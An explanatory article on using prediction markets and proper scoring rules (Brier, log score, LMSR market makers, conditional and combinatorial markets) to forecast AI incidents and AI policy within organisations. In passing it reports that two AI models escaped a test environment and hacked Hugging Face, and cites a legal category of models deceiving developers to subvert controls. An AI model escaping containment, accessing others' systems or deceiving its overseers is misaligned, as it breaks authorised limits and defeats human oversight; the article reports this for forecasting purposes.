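# Prediction markets and probability elicitation for AI incidents and AI policy inside organisations

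## What organisations ask their staff to forecast about AI, and how forecasts are scored

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so they can read the price as a probability. It is one of several ways to elicit probabilities, which means getting people to put a number on how likely an event is and giving them a reason to do so carefully. Companies have used such methods to forecast sales and product launches, and governments have used them to forecast geopolitical events. About 20% of all Google employees placed bets over three years on an internal market called Prophit, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

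Organisations that build, fund or govern AI could use the same methods to forecast two other kinds of event. The first is an AI incident, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The incident has to be defined precisely enough that a third party could judge whether it happened. The second is a policy outcome, meaning a decision by a government or by the organisation itself, such as a new law or a delayed model release.

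### Questions that a third party can settle

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI developer asks its staff, "Will our security team log, by 30 June 2027, at least one incident in which one of our models gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system?" Staff can forecast this because they know in advance how the question will be settled, meaning how someone will rule on whether the event happened. The table breaks the question into parts, alongside a policy question and a question about the developer's own conduct. All three questions are illustrations.

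| | AI incident | Policy outcome | Own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A model gains unauthorised access to a computer system | California gives a state agency power to order the immediate shutdown of an AI model | The company publishes the risk assessments that its safety framework promises for its next major model |
| Threshold | At least one incident, in a system outside the company | A statute; an executive order or a bill still in the legislature does not count | A summary of every promised assessment; a partial set counts as No |
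| Date | Logged from 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Becomes law by 31 December 2027 | By the end of release day |
| Source | The security team's incident log | The state's published statutes | The company's website, archived that day |
| Judge | The head of internal audit | An outside law firm | An outside auditor |

Two published templates cover most of these parts, but neither specifies a judge. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasters, gives the exact event, measurement source and settlement date for each question. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, adds a severity threshold, a geographic scope and the model's causal role. Abaluck's example is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people, with access to one named model as a substantial contributing factor.

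The threshold needs more thought than it usually gets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A Californian law known as SB 53 obliges developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, confines that term to four cases:

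- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

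A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack, which involved some 700 AI agents, "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). On the official's reading, a forecast question about reportable incidents at OpenAI would have resolved No despite the attack. The legal think tank LawAI found it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. An organisation therefore does better to set its threshold where its managers would act than to borrow one from a statute.

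A forecasting question can also fail because its source doesn't publish the answer. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to produce an anonymised summary every year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. That summary could settle a question about the state's total but not one about a particular company. Even the total is ambiguous, because members of the public as well as developers can use the reporting portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the summary counts only the incidents that the office has reviewed.

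In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how often such trouble arises. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions and asked an expert to settle 100 of them by hand. The expert annulled three, all because their data source was unavailable. Historically, about 8% of questions have been annulled on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform with human-written questions. Bosse and colleagues also found it hard to establish that something had not happened when it would not have been widely reported. The incident question above has this weakness, since an empty log may mean either that no incident occurred or that nobody recorded one, so staff are strictly forecasting what will be logged.

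Policy questions are easier to verify because statutes are public, but their timing is hard to forecast. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for emergency shutdown authority, wider incident reporting and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Such recommendations are still far from being law. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions on whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved No.

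People are most likely to dispute the answer to a forecasting question when it concerns the organisation's own conduct. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had released a model in breach of its own safety commitments. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group complained again in September, alleging that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Staff forecasts on "Will we keep our commitments?" would have had no agreed answer to be scored against. Careful wording helps, but a judge is still needed. All 1,499 questions in the Bosse study had passed a strict filter for ambiguity, yet three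 AI agents built on the same model did not all agree on the outcome of 131 of them.

Forecasting questions can cover a developer's decisions as well as breaches. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some internal work on a model called Astra until stronger security controls were in place. Its staff could have forecast that pause, but they could also have influenced it, which is a separate problem. Outsiders forecast developers' conduct too. Metaculus has asked whether some leading AI lab will have no internal safety team, and 35 forecasters put the chance at 64% for 2026. The meaning of that figure depends on how the question defines "leading" and "safety team".

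### Why managers may not already know

The simplest reason to ask many staff for forecasts is that no one person has all the information. An engineer may have seen a test fail, a lawyer may have read the draft bill, and someone in security may know that the logging is incomplete. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap between companies and governments, in which developers hold much of the relevant expertise and SB 53 is an attempt to reveal more of their evidence. Consulting one well-placed expert is not enough either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

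Delivering bad news can also be risky. LawAI points out that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents, and an employee who expects one may be similarly reluctant to tell a manager. The law offers limited protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of staff it protects. This evidence concerns the risk of speaking up and doesn't show how often people at AI developers keep quiet.

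A manager could avoid some of these problems by asking everyone for a number and taking the average, but with an ordinary average nobody is rewarded for accuracy. Someone who has studied the logs for a week gets the same weight as someone who guessed, and a person who shades their answer to please the boss faces no penalty.

### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for questioning experts, describes using scoring rules both to encourage honest and careful answers and to measure afterwards how good those answers were.

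A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the probability they believe. Some formulas reward misreporting instead. Suppose an organiser pays each person, in dollars, the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an incident has a 10% chance expects 82 cents from saying so (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) and 90 cents from saying 0%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper rule in terms of penalties. If S(P, Q) is the penalty that a person who believes Q expects from reporting P, the rule is proper when S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper when only the honest report minimises the expected penalty.

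Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), they are:

- Brier score = (p − y)², where lower is better;
- log score = ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

Some writers put a minus sign in front of the log score so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. The public tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

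An employee might believe that the incident has a 10% chance but report 1%, perhaps because a release is near. The expected scores are based on the employee's real belief, with a weight of 10% on the incident happening and 90% on it not happening.

| Report | Brier, incident | Brier, no incident | Expected Brier | Log, incident | Log, no incident | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.325 |
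| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0981 | −4.605 | −0.010 | −0.470 |

Both rules give the false report a worse score on average. But in the nine cases out of ten with no incident, the person who said 1% scores slightly better than an honest colleague.

The Brier and log scores differ in how they treat errors near zero. For a belief q and a report p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the gap between the two. Saying 1% while believing 10% adds 0.0081, and so does saying 59% while believing 50%. Under the log score, the first adds 0.144 and the second 0.016, because the logarithm responds to ratios. If the incident happens, each tenfold cut in the stated probability adds another 2.3 to the log penalty, without limit, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score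 to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. That includes organisations worried about rare, severe incidents.

Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, and no later success can repair the average (*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, 2018). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) includes a real case from a comparison of solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's average log score was infinite, although its Brier score (0.184) was better than that of a competitor from Trinity College Dublin (0.193). The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". An organiser can meet most of this objection by refusing forecasts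 below, say, 0.1%.

Neither rule does much to keep forecasts honest when the forecaster has a strong outside motive. A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. If an organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, an employee who believes the probability is 10% but reports 1% loses 81 cents on average. A bonus that depends on the release will easily outweigh that loss.

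### Calibration and discrimination

A single score combines two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. To illustrate, suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions about possible incidents, of which 10 turn out Yes.

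| Forecaster | Reports | What happened | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% on all 100 | 10 of 100 | Yes | No | 0.0900 |
| Ben | 40% on 20; 2.5% on 80 | 8 of 20; 2 of 80 | Yes | Yes | 0.0675 |
| Caro | 80% on 20; 20% on 80 | 8 of 20; 2 of 80 | No | Yes | 0.1240 |

Ana always forecasts the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, so her calibration is perfect but she can't help a manager decide which 20 projects to inspect. Caro picks out the same 20 projects as Ben, but her probabilities are far too high and her score is worse than Ana's. A manager could still use Caro's ranking and correct her probabilities once enough questions had settled.

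Bosse and colleagues found a milder form of the same trade-off when comparing two AI forecasters. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with a calibration error of 0.015 against 0.018, but it discriminated less well and had a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149).

Measuring either quality requires many resolved questions, and few questions about AI have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this shortage among the field's main gaps. Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough resolved questions, so Abaluck proposes asking the same forecasters about more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. This tests their skill on those events, but it is still an assumption that the skill carries over to catastrophes.

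### How a price and a poll each yield a probability

In a prediction market, the organiser issues a contract that pays, say, $1 if the security team logs the incident and nothing otherwise. If the price is 4 cents, an employee who believes the chance is 10% expects to gain 6 cents per contract, so has a reason to buy. Buying raises the price, and people who think it is too high have a reason to sell. The price when trading pauses roughly summarises what the traders believe, weighted by how much each was willing to stake. Each trade needs someone on the other side, and in a small organisation that is often an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price.

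In a forecasting poll, people state probabilities instead of trading. The organiser combines their answers with a formula and, once the outcome is known, scores each person with a proper scoring rule. If three people say 2%, 5% and 20%, the mean is 9% and the median is 5%, so the choice of formula matters. The organiser may also give more weight to people with good past scores. Unlike a market, a poll includes people who would not have traded, and it lets the organiser see how much forecasters disagree.

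The evidence on whether prediction markets and probability elicitation give accurate probabilities about AI varies in kind and strength. Theory predicts what people would report if they cared only about the payment. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of small group size or manipulation, because the experimenter knows the right answer, but participants usually trade on invented events. Company records show how market prices compared with actual sales figures and launch dates when the traders were staff with careers to protect. Government programmes have produced enough settled questions to measure calibration, mostly about geopolitics. Staff surveys record what people inside AI developers say they expect, but these answers are not scored. Case reports show that something can happen without showing how often. Few of the settled questions from these sources concern AI incidents, so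 a method's good record elsewhere is a reason to try it on AI risk but only weak evidence of how well it will do there.

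## How a subsidised market turns a few trades into a probability

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. An organisation's internal prediction market run this way would often have no usable price with only twenty participants. Suppose they can trade on whether the security team will log an incident by June. An engineer offers to buy at 3 cents, and a week later a colleague offers to sell at 15 cents. They don't trade, and the organiser learns only that the probability might be between 3% and 15%.

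The spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. It tends to be wide in a small market, partly because leaving an offer open is risky. If someone finds an intrusion on Saturday, the first colleague to hear can pay a seller who left an offer open 15 cents for a contract that will soon be worth $1. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, notes that offers left open for a long time are exposed to this kind of loss. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that posting an offer in a thin market (one with few traders or trades) gives away information with little chance of benefit. Few people post offers, so others have little reason to check the market.

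Getting all twenty people to trade at the same hour would not fully solve this. In an ordinary market one trader's gain is another's loss, so anyone who receives an offer should wonder what the other side knows. Economists have shown that rational people who trade only for profit should refuse to trade with each other. People trade more than this in real markets, but Hanson describes a case that could easily arise with AI incidents. One person knows something about the event, and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will trade with the informed person, so the price never reflects what that person knows.

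A subsidy removes this obstacle because traders as a group can then gain at the organiser's expense. Chen and Pennock point out that if the organiser also supplies an automated market maker, the price can reflect the information of even a single trader.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's design for such a program is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). In *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, Berg and Proebsting (2009) report using it to run many markets inside Microsoft.

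For a yes-or-no question, the program counts the Yes contracts (q₁) and No contracts (q₂) that traders hold. Each contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs. The program then calculates a cost function:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader whose purchase changes the counts pays the resulting increase in C. The price of a very small additional amount of Yes is the slope of C:

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

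Buying Yes raises p, buying No lowers it, and the two prices always add up to $1. If a question has more than two outcomes, the sum has one term for each. The organiser chooses b, the liquidity parameter, which controls how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

The name comes from a link with the log score. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln p = q₁ − C. Suppose a trader moves the price from p to p′ by buying Yes. If the event happens, the trader collects q₁′ − q₁ and has paid C′ − C, so the profit is

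(q₁′ − C′) − (q₁ − C) = b ln p′ − b ln p

This is b times the improvement in log score over the previous price. If the event does not happen, the same calculation gives b ln(1 − p′) − b ln(1 − p), which is a loss for someone who bought Yes. Because the log score is proper, a trader who cares only about average winnings and does not plan to trade again does best by moving the price to the probability they believe. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the mechanism as a shared scoring rule, in which anyone can replace the last report with their own if they agree to pay what the last person is owed.

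Here is how three trades might go with b = 100 and an opening price of 20%. All amounts are in dollars.

| Trader | Moves the price | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20% to 40% | 69.3 | −28.8 |
| Lawyer | 40% to 30% | −28.8 | 15.4 |
| Security analyst | 30% to 35% | 15.4 | −7.4 |
| All three together | 20% to 35% | 56.0 | −20.8 |

The final row depends only on the opening and closing prices, because the prices in between cancel out. The organiser pays $56.0 if the event happens and collects $20.8 if it doesn't, and more trades would not change this if the price still closed at 35%. The organiser's loss is therefore limited. It is largest when the market closes at 100% on the outcome that occurs, and is then b ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is that outcome's opening price. If n outcomes start with equal prices, the maximum loss is b ln n.

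### Choosing b

The table shows what b does to a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%.

| | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price after someone buys 10 Yes contracts | 73% | 52.5% |
| Cost of those 10 contracts | $6.20 | $5.12 |
| Average profit for someone who believes 80% and moves the price there | $1.93 | $19.3 |
| Organiser's maximum loss | $6.93 | $69.3 |

With b = 10, one careless purchase for about $6 moves the price by 23 percentage points. With b = 100, the same purchase hardly moves the price, but well-informed people need to spend far more before the price reflects what they know. The reward for informed trading and the organiser's maximum loss both rise in proportion to b.

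Bayesian Investor's *automated market makers and liquidity* (2013) recounts how the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting programme, made its market maker first too deep and then too shallow. In the first year, traders could earn a lot by pushing the opening price in a fairly obvious direction, so much of the reward went to information of little value. The organisers reduced the depth the next year. Prices then moved quickly to a crude estimate, and traders had little reason to refine it. This is one participant's account, but it suggests a simple precaution, which is to set the opening price at the organiser's best estimate instead of 50%. Hanson shows that this also minimises the organiser's expected payment.

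### What a subsidy buys when the event is rare

Suppose the organiser thinks an incident has a 2% chance, opens the market at that price and sets b = 100. An employee who believes the chance is 5% buys 94.7 Yes contracts for $3.11, which moves the price to 5%. If the incident happens, the employee's profit is about $92. By the employee's own estimate, the expected profit is 0.05 × 94.7 − 3.11, or about $1.63. The organiser could lose up to 100 × ln(1/0.02), or $391.

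That $1.63 might be enough for someone who already has the information and can trade in a minute, but it is too little to pay for an afternoon of reading logs. To raise the average gain to $100, roughly fair pay for two hours of skilled work, b would have to be about 6,140. The market maker's maximum loss would then be about $24,000, and the employee would have to stake $191 and expect to lose it 19 times out of 20.

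Correcting an overestimate is even less attractive. An employee who believes the probability is 1% has to spend $69.3 on No contracts to move the price from 2% to 1%, for an average gain of 31 cents. If the market used real money, the same sum in a savings account paying 4% a year would earn over four times as much in six months. The price of a rare incident can therefore stay too high even when somebody knows it is too high.

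The maximum loss greatly overstates what the organiser is likely to spend. Hanson shows that if the organiser's opening probabilities are right, the average payment can't exceed b times their entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For the 2% question, that limit is $9.80. An employee who initially agrees with the 2% could also expect to earn at most $9.80 by finding out for certain whether the incident will happen. With the same b, the limit would be $69.3 on a question that opens at 50%.

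Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) make this point more generally in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*. Earlier research had set a ceiling on the total subsidy without examining the prices at which organisers spend it. Under LMSR, the amount still available to reward informed traders is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the price approaches 0% or 100%. The organiser can change that pattern, at a cost, by using another design such as the constant-product market maker. Manifold Markets uses a variant of it, according to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025). Suppose the organiser sets both designs to lose at most $69.3 from an opening price of 50%. If the market instead opens at 2%, the constant-product design offers informed traders up to $19.4 on average, about twice as much as LMSR, but its maximum loss rises to $485. Chen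 and Pennock proved that for a given maximum loss, no market maker in a broad class can be deeper than another at every price.

A modest subsidy on a rare event thus mostly collects what staff already know. An organiser who wants new investigation would do better to pay staff directly for their time, or to ask about more common warning signs. A market on a near miss with a 30% chance would offer up to $61 at the same b = 100, but someone must then judge how near misses relate to serious incidents.

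### Three sources of error

So far the traders have cared only about average winnings and had enough cash to move the price all the way to their belief. Real employees are more cautious. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, model cautious traders and divide the gap between the price and the true probability into three parts:

- sampling error, which arises because each trader has only noisy evidence;
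- market-maker bias, the difference between the price that trading with the market maker settles on and the price the traders would reach by trading only with each other;
- convergence error, which remains when trading stops before the price has settled.

Sampling error does not depend on b, and roughly halves when the number of traders with independent evidence quadruples. Raising b reduces one of the other two errors but increases the other. When b is small, each trader can cheaply move the price towards their own opinion, so it swings back and forth and takes many trades to settle. A larger b reduces the swings, but cautious traders then stop buying well before the price reaches the probability they believe.

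The bias is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the model of Dudík and colleagues, the log-odds of the settled price are a weighted average of the traders' log-odds and the opening log-odds. Each trader's weight is their budget, roughly the amount they are comfortable risking, and the weight on the opening price is b. If ten employees with budgets of $100 each all believe the probability is 10%, and the market opens at 2%, the price settles at 8.7% with b = 100 and at 4.5% with b = 1,000. It settles at 2.5% with b = 6,140, the value that would have paid for two hours' work on the earlier question. A manager who saw that price would hardly notice that all ten employees disagreed with the opening price.

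This is a serious problem for markets on rare incidents, because the subsidy that makes research worthwhile also holds the price close to the organiser's first guess. Dudík and colleagues conclude that b should grow in proportion to the total cash traders are willing to spend. An organiser who wants a large b should therefore also give staff more to trade with.

The best b also depends on how many trades the organiser expects. Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders in a market with five outcomes. Larger values of b gave lower error when the market ran briefly, but smaller values did better as trades accumulated. A staff market may see only a few trades per question, which is a reason not to make b very small. However, the simulated traders were perfectly consistent and traded repeatedly, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but not a specific value of b.

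### Market makers that deepen with trading

The organiser has to choose b before knowing how many people will take part. Li and Vaughan say in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* that practitioners regard this choice as a "black art". LMSR cannot adjust to turnout, because its prices depend only on the difference between the numbers of Yes and No contracts. A market with 100 Yes contracts and 0 No contracts responds to the next trade exactly as one with 10,100 Yes and 10,000 No would.

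A liquidity-sensitive market maker becomes deeper as people trade. Li and Vaughan describe a version by Othman and colleagues that replaces the fixed b with α(q₁ + q₂), where α is a small number the organiser picks. Early trades move the price a lot and later ones move it less. But the Yes and No prices add up to more than $1. With α = 0.05 and equal numbers of each contract outstanding, both cost about 53.5 cents. An employee who believes anything between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to trade, so the organiser can't tell where in that range their belief falls. Othman and colleagues showed that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) explains that no market maker can have all three of these properties: a cost that stays the same when a trader splits up an order, prices that always add up to $1, and depth that grows with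 trading.

The excess over $1 can also earn back some of the subsidy if enough people trade and disagree. That seems unlikely with twenty employees, so plain LMSR with a well-chosen opening price is probably the better starting point for them. A large public market may eventually need no market maker, because once enough traders arrive, they can quote prices to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Polymarket, a public prediction market, began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book.

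### Should AI companies pay for the liquidity?

In their 2026 Empiricrafting essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh proposed that AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropic donors fund public prediction markets on the effects of AI. The markets would mainly cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. They also want contracts on AI capabilities, such as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. They argue that few people have a strong incentive to make forecasts detailed enough to guide a student's choice of career or a government's retraining programme.

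The essay explains that such markets have not grown by themselves because companies have shown little demand to insure against AI's effects on jobs, and because money tied up in a five-year contract could earn interest elsewhere. It describes two ways a funder can start a market. The funder can stake liquidity by putting capital on both sides of the contracts, so that others have something to trade against. The funder may then lose money on the contracts it ends up holding. Or it can sponsor liquidity by depositing money that rewards other people for narrowing the spread or adding depth. The three authors prefer sponsorship, which Polymarket already offers.

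For a market among twenty employees, staking through LMSR looks more practical. The organiser knows the maximum loss in advance, whereas sponsorship depends on people who want to spend time posting offers. Sponsorship also carries a risk in larger markets. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that paid liquidity programmes can make a market look easier to trade on average while making it harsher for slower or less informed traders, especially when news arrives. Employees with other work to do would often be the slower traders.

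Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh say they do not know how much sponsorship a market needs to aggregate information well, and they want to run experiments to find out. Some of the theory above helps to estimate the minimum, since a subsidy that pays experts less than their time is worth will attract little new research. But the theory can't determine how many experts there are or what they know.

Money for liquidity may also achieve little if traders have nothing to learn. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a sponsor who divides a fixed budget between liquidity, evidence gathering and settlement review for up to 60 contracts on dataset releases. Making liquidity ideal first raised the paper's measure of market performance by 0.37, while making information ideal first raised it by only 0.09. When each improvement came last, liquidity added nothing and information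 added 0.33. In the simulation, the sponsor needed liquidity first, so that traders could act on what they knew, and then got more from paying for better evidence.

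## Joint and conditional forecasts

Separate markets on whether a law passes and whether an incident occurs do not show how the two events are related, even if both markets are well subsidised. A manager preparing for the law wants to know how likely an incident is if the law passes. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. The manager can calculate it from a joint forecast, which gives a probability to each combination of events.

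Suppose that staff, taken together, hold these views about next year:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 6% | 34% | 40% |
| Law does not pass | 12% | 48% | 60% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

Dividing a cell by its row total gives the conditional forecast. The chance of an incident is 6/40, or 15%, if the law passes and 12/60, or 20%, if it doesn't. The manager could not have worked this out from the totals alone. With separate markets at 40% for the law and 18% for an incident, the chance of an incident if the law passes could be anywhere from 0%, if all of the 18% belongs in the bottom row, to 45%, if all of it belongs in the top row.

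A forecasting poll can ask people to fill in the four cells. If the law passes and an incident occurs, someone who gave the numbers above gets a log score of ln 0.06, or −2.81. Apart from rounding, this is the sum of ln 0.40 (−0.92) for the law and ln 0.15 (−1.90) for the incident given the law. The 20% in the other row doesn't affect the score. Whether or not the law passes, one of the two conditional forecasts can't be tested because its condition isn't met.

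### Contracts with a refund

Markets usually produce conditional forecasts through a contract with a refund. A buyer pays 15 cents. If the law passes, the contract pays $1 if an incident occurs and nothing otherwise. If the law does not pass, the organiser returns the 15 cents. Sun, Hanson and colleagues point out in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) that this is equivalent to buying two ordinary contracts. On the numbers above, the first costs 6 cents and pays $1 if the law passes and an incident occurs. The second costs 9 cents (60% of 15 cents) and pays 15 cents if the law does not pass.

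Because of the refund, traders need no opinion about the law itself, but the refund also reduces their expected gain. Someone who believes the chance of an incident given the law is 25% expects to gain 10 cents per contract if the law passes, but only 4 cents overall. If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, the organiser would refund the trader 95% of the time and the expected gain would fall to half a cent.

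With a logarithmic market maker and b = 100, moving the conditional price from 15% to 25% puts $12.50 of the trader's money at risk. If the law were certain to pass, the trader's expected profit would be $3.38. If the law has a 5% chance of passing, the expected profit is 17 cents, less than the 25 cents that $12.50 would earn in six months at 4% a year. The organiser can restore the expected profit to $3.38 by making b twenty times larger. The organiser's average payment need not rise much above that of an ordinary market, because the organiser usually pays nothing. But the organiser's maximum loss rises from $190 to about $3,800, and the trader has to put up $250.

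*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the nuisance of refunds as one reason prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions. Organisers can sometimes make refunds less likely by choosing a more probable condition that carries much of the same information, such as a bill passing one chamber of the legislature.

### One market maker for every combination

A separate market for each condition would also divide a small group of traders among many questions. Hanson proposed combinatorial markets to avoid this. A single market maker keeps a probability for every combination of events, and people can trade on any of them. The pricing formula is the same as for a single question with many outcomes, with one term for each combination.

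In this example, a lawyer thinks the law would make developers more careful and cuts the chance of an incident given the law from 15% to 10%, again with b = 100.

| Combination | Before | After | Lawyer's profit if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and incident | 6% | 4% | −$40.5 |
| Law, no incident | 34% | 36% | $5.7 |
| No law, incident | 12% | 12% | $0 |
| No law, no incident | 48% | 48% | $0 |

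As with a refund, the lawyer neither wins nor loses anything if the law fails. The trade also leaves the probability of the law at 40%, so someone who understands the law's effects but not the legislature can trade without also betting on the vote. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) notes that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule with this property.

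The overall chance of an incident has fallen from 18% to 16%. If a colleague who has been counting votes raises the probability of the law from 40% to 60%, the chance of an incident falls again, to 14%, even though nobody has traded on incidents directly. Each trade updates every related price, which is the main attraction for an organisation with few traders.

A joint market need not require a larger subsidy than separate markets. With n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ combinations, and if they start out equally likely, the organiser's maximum loss is b ln 2ⁿ. This equals n times b ln 2, the maximum total loss from n separate markets. With ten questions and b = 100, the organiser could lose at most $693 in either design.

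The difficulty is computational. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, twenty have just over a million, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. To find the price of one event, the market maker has to add up the prices of all the combinations in which it happens. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that keeping these prices exactly right is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is always fast. Earlier systems listed every combination and could handle only about 20 related questions.

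The usual solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each event only to the few events that directly affect its probability, with a small table of conditional probabilities for each event. If each of twenty events depends directly on at most two others, 80 numbers are enough to calculate the probability of any of the million or so combinations. The software groups linked events into overlapping clusters and passes each change from one cluster to the next. Computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster but only in proportion to the number of clusters. Laskey and colleagues used this method to run live markets with 600 questions and simulated markets with more than 10,000.

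The saving depends on the assumption that events without a direct link are related only through the events between them. A trader who knows of another relationship can't trade on it until somebody adds a link, and each link can make a cluster bigger. Questions about AI might not satisfy the assumption, because a single leap in capabilities could change the odds of nearly everything at once. The organiser could partly address this by adding a question about the leap itself and linking the others to it.

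Conditional bets can also tie up a lot of money. Suppose at most one of nine rival versions of the law can pass, and an employee wants to buy a 15-cent contract on an incident under each. The nine contracts cost $1.35, but at least eight will be refunded, so the employee is certain to get $1.20 back and is risking only 15 cents. A system that doesn't account for this will lock up the whole $1.35 until the legislature acts. Sun and colleagues solved the problem by calculating each trader's worst result across all combinations and allowing any trade that keeps that result at zero or above.

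### What happened in DAGGRE and SciCast

Laskey, Hanson and their colleagues at George Mason University built two public markets of this kind. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for both.

| | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | World events | Science and technology |
| Dates | October 2011 to May 2013 | November 2013 to 2015 |
| Participants | Over 3,000 made at least one forecast | Over 10,000 users |
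| Open questions | About 100 | About 800 |
| Forecasts per day | About 80, from about 20 people | About 200 |

DAGGRE began as an ordinary market and added conditional trading in October 2012, about eight months before it ended. Its forecasters could change a conditional probability only when the two events were in the same cluster. SciCast let people add their own links between events, but required a larger bet if the link needed a lot of extra computing.

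An internal version could struggle to attract enough forecasts. SciCast had more users than most AI developers have staff, yet the typical question received a forecast only about once every four days. Its users played mainly for points. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small cash payments for activity produced large spikes in trading, whereas badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The team then tried paying for accuracy over four months, with $2,250 in Amazon credit for each of the top 15 forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135.

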